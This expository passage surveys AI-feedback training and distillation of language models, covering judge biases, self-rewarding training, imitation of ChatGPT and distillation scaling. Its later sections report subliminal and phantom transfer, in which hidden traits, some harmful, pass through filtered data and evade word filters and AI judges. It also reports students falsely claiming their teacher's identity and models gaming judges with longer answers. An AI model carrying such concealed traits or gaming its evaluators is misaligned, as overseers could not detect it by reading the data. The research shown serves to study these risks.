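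The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues' successful judges had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When the researchers skipped that step and used reinforcement learning alone, over-optimisation returned. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone. Their gold judge also answered without reasoning first, so its preferences may have been closer to those of the answer-only judges. When they asked a different, larger judge to compare the stories, it chose those from training with answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which shows no clear preference. High ratings also did not rule out obvious faults. In one setting, 94% of the top-rated model's stories opened with the same line.

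Both groups found that larger judges were generally better, and in the story experiments this was still true when the judge was larger than the model it trained. A larger judge delays the turning point but doesn't remove it. Another remedy is to collect fresh labels on the new model's answers, retrain the reward model and repeat the process. Wolf and colleagues did this for four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model instead of people to supply the labels. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best by a wide margin. But gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried. Restarting from the original chat model each round was safer than continuing from the previous round's, which often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Their chat model had only 410 million parameters, which is very small by current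 standards.

### Labels from a list of principles

With AI feedback, a chat model labels the answers instead of human raters. *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced Anthropic's version, in which people write a short list of principles and a chat model uses them to criticise and revise answers and to choose between pairs of answers. Developers then train a reward model on its choices, and the rest of the procedure is the same as with human labels. Anthropic trained an assistant this way without any human labels on which answers were harmful. Its researchers wanted to learn how AI could help supervise AI, and to stop the evasive replies their previous assistant gave to awkward requests. They also wanted rules that people could read and a developer could change without paying for a new set of labels.

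The general name for this is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2023 comparison by Lee and colleagues in which RLAIF performed about as well as training on human feedback. But a model that labels 100,000 pairs has the same quirks throughout, so its mistakes don't cancel out, just as they don't when raters all copy one chatbot. The reward model will learn those quirks as if they were part of what makes a response good.

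### What AI judges favour

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) recounts that early studies found AI judges agreed well with people but favoured long answers, and that swapping the order of two answers could change the verdict. Some such quirks are easy to correct. Many evaluators now run each comparison in both orders and count a contradiction as a tie, and a later version of AlpacaEval corrects for length.

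Judges' preference for their own text is harder to measure. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. The difference was only 0.97 places for the strongest model overall, a version of Claude Opus, so self-preference didn't simply increase with quality. But the result depended on the measure. One GPT model ranked its own answers above 93.7% of the competition, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges did. It presumably gave low scores in general, which is why the researchers relied on ranks.

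A model that gives itself high scores may deserve them. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between the scores it gave itself and those it gave others, but nearly every other judge also rated its work highly. No significant self-preference remained after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that hardly distinguished good work from bad.

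On tests with right answers, a judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, rather than because it favors its own output. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference. Much of the older evidence lacks this control and probably overstates the bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used other strong models to estimate the true quality of the answers, still found some self-preference, which varied with the style of the answers and the judge's post-training data.

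### Preference leakage

If shared training data can make a judge favour a style, the judge might also favour models that learned that style from models related to it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate student on each set of answers, always starting from the same base model. The three teachers then judged the students against one another on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

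Their leakage score compares how often two judges pick the same student as the winner. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's 60% of the time, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student 40% of the time. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is a fifth above it, so the score for this student is 20%. The researchers average this with the corresponding score for Gemini's student. A student that really is better should win more often with both judges, so its quality doesn't count as leakage.

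With students based on Mistral 7B, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. In a perfectly symmetrical case, this would mean that each judge gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other judge gave that student 38%. Llama and Gemini scored 16.4%. GPT-4o and Llama scored −0.1%, so the effect is not universal. The researchers then varied the relation between the judge and the teacher, again with GPT-4o and Gemini:

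| Relation of the teacher to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, trained on the same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge, trained on different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same developer, older series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

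The second and third rows matter most for long chains. In both, the judge's student wrote the training text for another student, and the judge favoured this "grandchild" almost as much as it would have favoured its own student. A style apparently survives an extra generation with little loss, whereas accuracy falls quickly along a chain of independent errors.

The bias came mostly from the style and format of the students' answers. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% (they had to use a newer Gemini as judge for this test). Neutralising the format had about the same effect, and changing the wording had a smaller one. The judges did no better than guessing at recognising their own students' work, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Leakage was lowest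 on mathematical questions.

Training a student on a teacher's answers produced leakage of 23.6%, but training it with DPO on the teacher's preference labels produced only 5.2%, which fits with how little information a label contains. Mixing in answers written by humans or other models reduced the leakage in proportion, with no safe threshold. On public leaderboards, the three Vicuna models, which were trained on ChatGPT's answers, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher with a GPT-4 judge than with human voters. Three models are too few to prove anything. One could also object that a judge with a consistent standard of style will favor students that match it, and that this is taste more than error. Even so, a developer who wants to know whether one student is better still gets a different answer from each judge.

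The best remedy they tried was to measure the judge's bias on a separate set of examples and adjust its verdicts. On human-labelled pairs, this cut the excess of errors in favour of GPT-4's students from 17.8 points to 7.3. Telling the judge to be fair did not help.

### Models that judge themselves

In self-rewarding training, the model being trained also judges its own answers. Yuan and colleagues wanted a reward model that would improve along with the chat model. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written demonstrations and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. The researchers made a preference pair from the best and worst answers, trained the model on these pairs with DPO, and repeated the process with the improved model.

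| | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of answers (start = 100) | 100 | 142 | 234 |
| School mathematics problems solved (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The model became a better judge without any new grading examples, and in a small blind comparison the researchers themselves also preferred the later versions. But its answers more than doubled in length, and AI judges tend to rate longer answers higher. The model also got slightly worse at mathematics, where answers can be checked. The researchers think the method mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge better, and they expected the gains to run out.

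*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a step to self-rewarding training in which the model also judged its own judgements and trained on the better ones. The method discarded pairs whose preferred answer was too long, and average length hardly changed. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the score rose from 7.99 after the first round to 8.34 after the third, then fell to 8.29 in the fourth. The model's agreement with reference judgements peaked earlier, at 66.6% in the second round, and fell to 63.0% by the fourth. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same length control improved only from 7.91 to 8.03 over four rounds. Much of the progress in the original self-rewarding experiment may therefore have come from longer answers.

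One reason for the levelling off is that a model produces fewer bad answers as it improves, so the pairs stop being informative. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) measured this with Llama 3.1 8B. Within a few rounds, the difference in score between preferred and rejected answers had shrunk to a ninth of its original size, and the answers themselves had become much more alike. The paper proposes taking the rejected answers from an earlier version of the model and the preferred ones from a later version. OLMo 3's developers kept the contrast large by a cruder method, pairing answers from a big model with answers from a tiny one.

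*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) presents a more optimistic theory. In its mathematical model, the influence of a poor starting point shrinks exponentially from round to round, and the remaining error falls with the square root of the number of samples. This happens because repeated training makes the language model more consistent with itself. That would explain how training can overcome a weak start, but a model can also be consistently wrong, and nothing in the loop would detect the error.

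A better judge would not remove every limit either. In *EvoCoT* (2025), models wrote their own reasoning for problems whose correct answers they were given, so they didn't have to judge their own answers. Qwen2.5 7B's score still slipped to 52.9 after rising from 51.2 to 53.5, and Llama 3.1 8B's had begun to decline by the second round. The researchers suspect that the weaker model couldn't write good enough reasoning to learn from, even when given the answer.

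## What a model copies when it is trained on another model's answers

A model that can't write good enough training answers for itself can borrow them from a stronger one. Given a prompt x and a teacher's answer of T tokens, y₁, …, y_T, training raises

log p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the student's probability and the sum runs over all the tokens of the answer. This is the rule for training a base model, applied to the answer alone, and every token has the same weight in it. In a reply about a battle, the student gains as much from predicting the colon before a list as from predicting the year, if it was equally unsure of both.

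The form of a teacher's answers recurs more often than most of their content. Suppose that 50,000 of a teacher's 100,000 answers open with a short overview, and that the student at first gives such an opening a probability of 10%. Raising this to 80% adds log 8, or about 2.1, to the log-likelihood of each of those answers, or about 104,000 in total. The year a small museum opened appears in only one answer, so raising its probability from 1% to 90% adds a total of 4.5. A student should therefore learn its teacher's manner early and most of the teacher's facts late or never.

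### ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge

In 2023 many people in the technology industry believed that imitation would soon erase the lead of companies like OpenAI. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this belief by training imitation models. The researchers started from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, and used between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Most of the data consisted of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, with about 50,000 from the site ShareGPT and 10,000 from ChatGPT bots on Discord. Another 27,000 answers came from a research collection.

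In the first tests, 71 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. About 70% of the best imitator's answers were rated equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends but favored ChatGPT somewhat more. Ratings soon stopped improving as the researchers added imitation data, and kept improving only when they used a larger base model.

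Tests with known answers gave different results. The researchers tested two kinds of imitation on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions about things that have Wikipedia articles. Broad imitation used the mixed conversations, while targeted imitation used 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written after seeing a few examples from the benchmark. The peer-reviewed version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), repeats the comparison for news summaries, scored by how many words they share with a reference summary.

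| Training on ChatGPT's answers | Factual questions, 7B | Factual questions, 13B | News summaries, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 | 27.3 |
| Broad | 10 | 15 | 30.7 |
| Targeted | 22 | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 | 39.9 |

The 13B model that raters put level with ChatGPT on most prompts answered half as many factual questions correctly as ChatGPT did, and fewer than it had before imitation training. The format of its answers may explain some of that fall. The benchmark counts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly, and a model trained on chatty replies may put the right name inside a longer sentence. Targeted imitation probably raised the score for a similar reason, since 6,000 pairs can't contain many of the facts in the test but do give the model plenty of practice in answering briefly. But format can't explain everything, because broad imitation also brought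 no improvement in programming, school mathematics or a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It did help with summaries, perhaps because the facts for a summary are already in the prompt.

The researchers then measured how closely the 13B imitator's style matched ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so they also compared two sets of ChatGPT's answers with each other to get a rough upper limit on how close the match could be.

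| Compared with ChatGPT's answer | Before training | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By the end of training, the imitator's answers were almost as similar to ChatGPT's as ChatGPT's were to one another. After 20 million tokens, it had fully matched ChatGPT's authoritative tone and mostly matched its other habits. One pair of answers shows how this similarity could mislead a rater. Asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on an older one, both models wrote an overview, a numbered list and a closing summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but the imitator's was entirely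 wrong. A crowd worker would need some training in machine learning, or a lot of time, to notice.

Gudibande and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Some of the test questions may have been in ChatGPT's training data, which would exaggerate the gap between the models. They collected their imitation data by simple methods and used it only for demonstrations, although they could also have used ChatGPT as a judge for reinforcement learning. The imitation data was also about a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data, so they left open whether a vast and varied dataset would do better. In the abstract of the paper's first version, they called imitation a false promise. In the later version, they called it useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but said it fell short of its full promise. The experiments cover ordinary chat answers and the base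 models of 2023, and training on teachers' written-out reasoning has since achieved much more.

### Whether imitation teaches guessing

A student that fails to learn its teacher's facts may still learn to talk as if it had them. Leo Gao, who later led the study of over-optimisation with a gold reward model, made this argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum. (Behaviour cloning is another name for training on demonstrations.) His demonstrator is a person who knows something that the model doesn't. If h stands for the missing knowledge, the best the model can do is

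P(answer) = Σₕ P(answer | h) P(h).

Drawing an answer from this distribution amounts to guessing a value of h and then answering as though it were known.

Suppose that a teacher, asked who designed a certain town hall, always gives a name without hedging. The student considers three architects possible, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. To fit the teacher's answers to questions of this kind as well as it can, it should name each architect that often, in the teacher's confident tone. If its probabilities are accurate, it will be right

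0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

of the time. Admitting doubt would lower its training score, because the teacher never does so here.

A student that knows more than the demonstrator may ask for information it doesn't need, or give a worse answer than it could. Differences in skill matter too, so a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it copies will use a calculator too rarely. Gao thought that reinforcement learning could help, since an overconfident model gets less reward, but it risks over-optimisation.

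Gudibande and colleagues applied the argument to model teachers and also credited it to a 2023 talk by John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. They agreed with him that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use that knowledge. On this view, a more capable teacher can be a worse choice because more of its answers contain facts the student didn't learn in pretraining.

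In an early controlled test, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues trained models to answer factual questions from memory and varied the share of examples that contained facts new to the model. The models learned these examples much more slowly than those consistent with their existing knowledge. They also became more likely to give false answers, in proportion to how many of the new-fact examples they had learned.

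That result fits the guessing argument, but it has another possible explanation, which Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues tested in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained a model on 8,000 questions it had always answered correctly and 8,000 it never had, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Over the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the test facts reached 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model began to learn the new facts. When the training contained only facts the model already knew, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

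The new facts did harm mostly by disturbing the model's memory of similar ones. For example, learning that the invented place "Bergadena" is in Greece makes the model more likely to put Milan there. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which country various invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes for names. The model learned both sets perfectly, and in both it was learning to state things it hadn't known, so if the damage came from a habit of guessing, both should have caused it. With 10,000 invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points for the realistic names and only 2.1 for the codes. With a million, it fell by 39 points for the realistic names and at most 4 for the codes. Names that were partly realistic and partly code caused losses in between.

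Interference explains why models forget, but these experiments don't settle whether models guess, because every test question was one the model had once answered correctly. Gao's argument is about questions whose answers the model never knew. A 2024 analysis, summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), gives that argument some support. It found that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions the way such questions were answered in their training examples. A student whose teacher always produces a name will then produce a name, and one whose demonstrations admit ignorance in the right places could learn to admit it. But the right places depend on what the student knows, and the teacher's answers reflect its own knowledge instead.

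Forgetting also occurs with real imitation data. Kaplan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 15,000 of Alpaca's demonstrations. At the point where they would have stopped training, an AI judge preferred the model's answers 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8% before training. Its accuracy on factual questions finished at 79.5%, down from 82.0%. Adding a KL penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model avoided most of the damage. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 85.2% and the judge's preference to 52.3%, so a model can learn a teacher's style without losing facts.

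### Refusals and borrowed names

Copying a model's style is useful when its developer has put work into that style. OpenAI spent a great deal of effort training ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests and avoid abusive language, and the imitation models trained by Gudibande and colleagues picked up much of this behavior from ordinary conversations. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to elicit offensive continuations, their 13B model's output became less toxic as the amount of imitation data increased. The model had learned to decline the way ChatGPT does. An imitator also picks up its teacher's weaknesses and biases. If OpenAI's raters misjudged which requests ChatGPT should refuse, an imitator will tend to repeat the mistake.

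A student can even learn to claim its teacher's identity. If the training conversations include the question "Who made you?", ChatGPT's reply mentions OpenAI, and the student learns to predict that reply. The reply is short and nearly always the same, so it is about as easy to learn as a list format, but it is false when the student gives it. OLMo 3's makers guarded against this by removing answers that mention other AI developers.

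### Subliminal learning

Refusals and company names appear in the text of demonstrations, so a developer can search for them. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described a case in which the student picks up a trait with no sign of it in the text. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their study in 2026.

The researchers first give the teacher an instruction, such as "You love owls," then show it a few numbers and ask for more. In an example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the prompt contains 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the teacher continues with 654, 823, 571 and so on. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The student starts as the same model as the teacher, without the instruction, and trains on the remaining replies. Finally, the researchers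 ask the student in many ways to name its favourite animal.

According to the Spanish news agency EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan "subliminalmente" rasgos no deseados*, students of a GPT-4.1 teacher that preferred owls named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. Results were similar for other animals and for trees. The researchers also used teachers with harmful tendencies and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from their output, but some of the students still encouraged crime and violence. The title of Hughes's (2026) Live Science article on the study, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, gives an idea of the tone.

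Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student came from the same model, and they had a theoretical reason to expect this. Two copies of a network use their weights in the same way. Suppose a small change to the teacher's weights makes it express a preference for owls and also slightly alters the numbers it generates. A student trained to match those numbers will tend to change its weights in the same direction, and so pick up some of the preference for owls. If the student started from different weights, the changes that reproduce the numbers need not have any connection with owls.

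*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how similar teacher and student must be for the student to pick up the teacher's favourite animal from number sequences. It used small base models with 160 million parameters, some of which shared the same random starting weights or the same pretraining text in the same order. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among these was 35.3 percentage points. When only the order of the text differed, the figures were 47% and 6.0 points. When the starting weights differed as well, they were 19% and 0.8 points. Transfer between different models does occur, but with number sequences it is usually slight.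 The strongest cases also tended to need such long training that the student's general language ability suffered.

Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, blamed a popular shortcut for fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a small addition to them,

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

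in which B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the size of the addition, and the rank r limits how complicated it can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. The Qwen model they used normally receives a standard opening message that tells it that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. After training with this message on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, one set of students named the wolf 50.4% of the time. Without the message they did so 12.9% of the time, not far above the 8.9% of the untrained model.

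Feng and colleagues traced the pattern across ranks to the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Nief and colleagues had used one rate for all ranks, but low ranks need a larger one. With the rate adjusted for each rank, the lowest rank transmitted the most. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also produced a strong preference, so LoRA isn't necessary. Repeating 10,000 sequences forty times had much less effect than adding new ones. Their explanation is that a preference for cats is a simple way to account for the numbers, and that a student with little freedom to change, or too many examples to memorise, tends to learn simple solutions.

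Related experiments come closer to normal practice than training on lists of random numbers does. In phantom transfer, which Feng and colleagues also studied, a teacher with a hidden preference for something such as the United Kingdom answers ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection. Word filters and an AI judge told what to look for remove suspicious answers, but students trained on the rest still acquire the preference, even if they come from a different model family. Later work explains that the family matters less here because the answers keep faint traces of the preference in their meaning, which people and AI judges can often find by reading them. A student can also pick up a bias from text its teacher didn't write. A third method uses the teacher's probabilities to select preference pairs from an existing collection. It keeps pairs in which an instruction such as "You really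 love owls" would make the teacher lean more towards the answer marked as preferred, and trains the student only on those pairs.

A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for each token can pick up preferences that the text doesn't show. Tang and colleagues had a student write its own continuations of ordinary documents while a teacher with a preference for bears supplied its probabilities for every next token. They removed text that mentioned bears. The preference still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in the main comparison, starting from the same model as the teacher gave no consistent advantage. The preference passed on partly because the teacher kept giving the word "bear" a slightly higher probability than another model would, even though the word never appeared, and the student learned those probabilities. When the researchers left animal names out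 of the calculation, transfer fell sharply, but some remained between copies of the same model.

Most of this work concerns favourite animals and similar preferences, and it is still unclear which more complicated habits can spread this way. The number experiments matter most to developers when a new model is trained on the output of a closely related one, such as when a company trains on its own model's output. Developers can't tell whether the data is safe by reading it, because Feng and colleagues used the same number sequences and got results ranging from almost no transfer to very strong transfer by changing only the training settings.

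## When training on a stronger model's answers stops helping

The imitation models of 2023 soon reached a plateau, after which training on more of ChatGPT's answers improved their style but not their test scores. Two years later, models trained on a reasoning model's worked solutions made very large gains on tests with checkable answers. So imitation doesn't always lead to this plateau, and developers can influence some of the conditions that cause it.

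### The students of DeepSeek-R1

R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It learned this mainly through reinforcement learning on checked answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the developers then trained six smaller open models to imitate 800,000 samples of R1's output, without any reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of problems each model solved in a single attempt.

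| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3% | 49.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 16.0% | 65.0% |
| R1 student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| R1 student, Llama 8B | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| R1 student, Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| R1 student, Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| R1 student, Llama 70B | 70.0% | 65.2% |
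| R1 itself, 671B | 79.8% | 71.5% |

The smallest student solved three times as many competition problems as GPT-4o, but its science score was 16 points lower. Science questions require more factual knowledge, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store little of it.

The developers also tested whether a student model could have learned as much without a teacher. They gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. It reached 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, while the same base model trained on R1's answers reached 72.6% and 62.1%. This is one comparison using one recipe, and it leaves out the cost of making R1. The developers thought that reinforcement learning could have improved the students further, and that advancing "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" might still require stronger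 base models and more reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek later got an even better result by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the output of an updated R1. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives the model's AIME 2024 score as 86%, higher than the original R1's. The problems had been public for more than a year by then, so some may have been in its training data.

### The choice of prompts

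A student learns from its teacher only on the kinds of prompts it trains on. On other prompts, it relies on its base model and any general habits it has picked up.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of questions matters. In more than 1,000 experiments, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on sets of 31,600 questions and answers, with R1 usually writing the answers. After training on competitive programming questions, the model averaged 27.5 on programming tests and 47.9 on mathematics tests. With a set of mathematics questions that a model had written, it averaged 12.4 in programming and 58.8 in mathematics. With questions from organic chemistry textbooks, it averaged only 8.4 in programming but 52.1 in mathematics, higher than with the programming questions. The habit of reasoning at length seems to carry over between subjects more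 easily than the ability to write programs does.

Taking questions from the best one or two sources gave better results than combining questions from eight or sixteen.

Strong reasoning doesn't guarantee success at other kinds of work. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares models on agent tasks, which require many actions in a row, such as repairing a piece of software. R1's 7B student, which solved over half of the AIME problems, scored 2.5 or less on every test. SWE-Lego, a 32B model trained for software work, scored 51.0 on two of them, though some of that difference must come from its size.

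Adding more prompts continues to help, but each further gain takes more prompts than the last. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, trained Qwen3's 8B base model on answers from the OpenThoughts collection. The model scored 60% on AIME 2024 after 400,000 prompts, and the company estimated from the training curve that 70% would take about 2 million. If every ten points continued to require five times as many prompts, 80% would take about 10 million.

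Reusing questions is an easier way to get more data. Guha and colleagues had the teacher answer each question many times, which enlarged the collection at least sixteenfold and considerably improved the students. Their final model, OpenThinker3, trained on 1.2 million examples and averaged 55.3 over twelve tests, compared with 42.9 for R1's own 7B student. But it scored slightly lower (10.2 against 12.4) on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts.

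Two other projects from 2025, s1 and LIMO, each used only about 1,000 hand-picked difficult problems. A collection that small can't contain much knowledge, so any improvement must come largely from abilities the base model already had. When Guha and colleagues trained the same 7B model on different collections, their own data gave better results than the s1 and LIMO data, so for a student of that size, at least, careful selection didn't make up for having less data.

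### The information in each answer

These worked solutions give a student far more to learn from than the final answers alone. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it contains at most about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000) and doesn't show how to solve the problem. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems, and a student can learn from every token. The solution also breaks a problem that the student can't solve into steps, most of which it can do.

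A correct final answer is less important. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing wrong answers from their data, and none improved the students significantly. A solution with a wrong final answer may still contain thousands of sound steps. Removing it can also remove a hard question, from which the student can learn more than from an easy one.

### The gap between student and teacher

R1's six students all trained on the same samples, yet their AIME scores ranged from 28.9% to 72.6%, so the base models made a large difference. Size accounted for only part of that difference, since the 70B Llama student did slightly worse in mathematics than the 32B Qwen student.

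A better teacher helps up to a point, which depends on the student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this at Apple with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Their students learned to predict English web text by matching the teacher's probabilities for every token. The researchers then measured each model's loss, which is the average of −log p for the true next token, so lower is better. The student's loss followed a formula of this form:

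L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens the student trains on. A, B and the exponents are constants fitted to the results. The second term measures how far the student falls short of the teacher, and it shrinks if the student is larger or trains on more tokens. The factor g, which stands for a longer expression, grows as the teacher gets better.

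Improving the teacher therefore has two opposite effects. Suppose a better teacher has a loss of 2.2 instead of 2.4, but the student's shortfall grows from 0.3 to 0.6 because the teacher is harder to imitate. The student's loss then rises from 2.7 to 2.8. Busbridge and colleagues observed this "capacity gap" in real students, who got worse once the teacher improved past a certain point. The teacher's size mattered only through its effect on the teacher's loss. Larger students could benefit from better teachers. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that training a student for longer also changes which teacher is best for it.

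In the same experiments, ordinary training on text did at least as well as imitating a teacher when the student had enough text and computing power. Imitation was more efficient only when the student's training budget was below a threshold, which rose with the student's size, and when the teacher already existed or would have other uses.

These models were small by the standards of chat models and only predicted web text, so their exact curves may not apply to worked solutions. But a better model can be a worse teacher with worked solutions too. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B than from R1, even though QwQ scored lower on the tests they cared about. The capacity gap could explain this, or QwQ's solutions may have been easier for the student to learn because both models come from Alibaba's Qwen family.

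### How small errors add up

Long answers give a student more opportunities to go wrong. If it makes a slip at 1% of steps, the chance that it completes 100 steps without one is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366,

so only 36.6% of its 100-step answers are free of slips. How much this matters depends on what it does next. A student that recovers immediately gets one step in 100 wrong on average. If every step after the first slip is also wrong, the average is 37. Imitation may not teach recovery, because a teacher that never loses a minus sign never shows what to do after losing one.

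Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a student's errors can compound, so that the bound on its total loss grows with the square of the task's length. If ε is the error rate in situations the teacher visits and T is the number of steps, the total loss can be on the order of εT². For example, a student that has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step and never recovers gets an average of 4.9 steps wrong in a 100-step answer and 18.8 in a 200-step answer, nearly four times as many.

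Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this bound is often too pessimistic. They analysed a student that uses one network for every step and trains with −log p, as language models do. For a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation, the student's shortfall in reward is at most of the order of

R log|Π| / n,

where R is the largest total reward for the task, |Π| is the number of different behaviours the student could represent, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear. If each answer earns one reward for being right, a longer answer needn't require more demonstrations. If every step earns a reward, R itself grows with length, but the shortfall then grows only in proportion to T. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks were indeed no harder to imitate. Small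 language models gave a similar but less tidy result.

These bounds assume that the student can represent the teacher's behaviour exactly. A 7B model can't reproduce everything a 671B model does, so some errors will remain however many demonstrations it gets. Chat models also choose their words partly at random, and when the teacher does this, the squared growth can return unless mistakes are easy to repair. Compounding error may therefore come partly from the gap between student and teacher.

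Student models learn to recover from mistakes more easily when the teacher is a reasoning model. R1, for example, often checks its own steps and goes back when it finds a mistake, so its solutions can contain both the mistake and the correction, and the student trains on both.

### Training on the student's own attempts

A more direct remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher assesses every token of it. The score for the token yₜ is

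log p_teacher(yₜ) − log p_student(yₜ),

where both models have seen the prompt and everything the student has written so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it only 0.06, the score is −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is +0.4 and the token becomes more likely. Reinforcement learning on checked answers provides one score for the whole answer, which doesn't tell the student where it went wrong.

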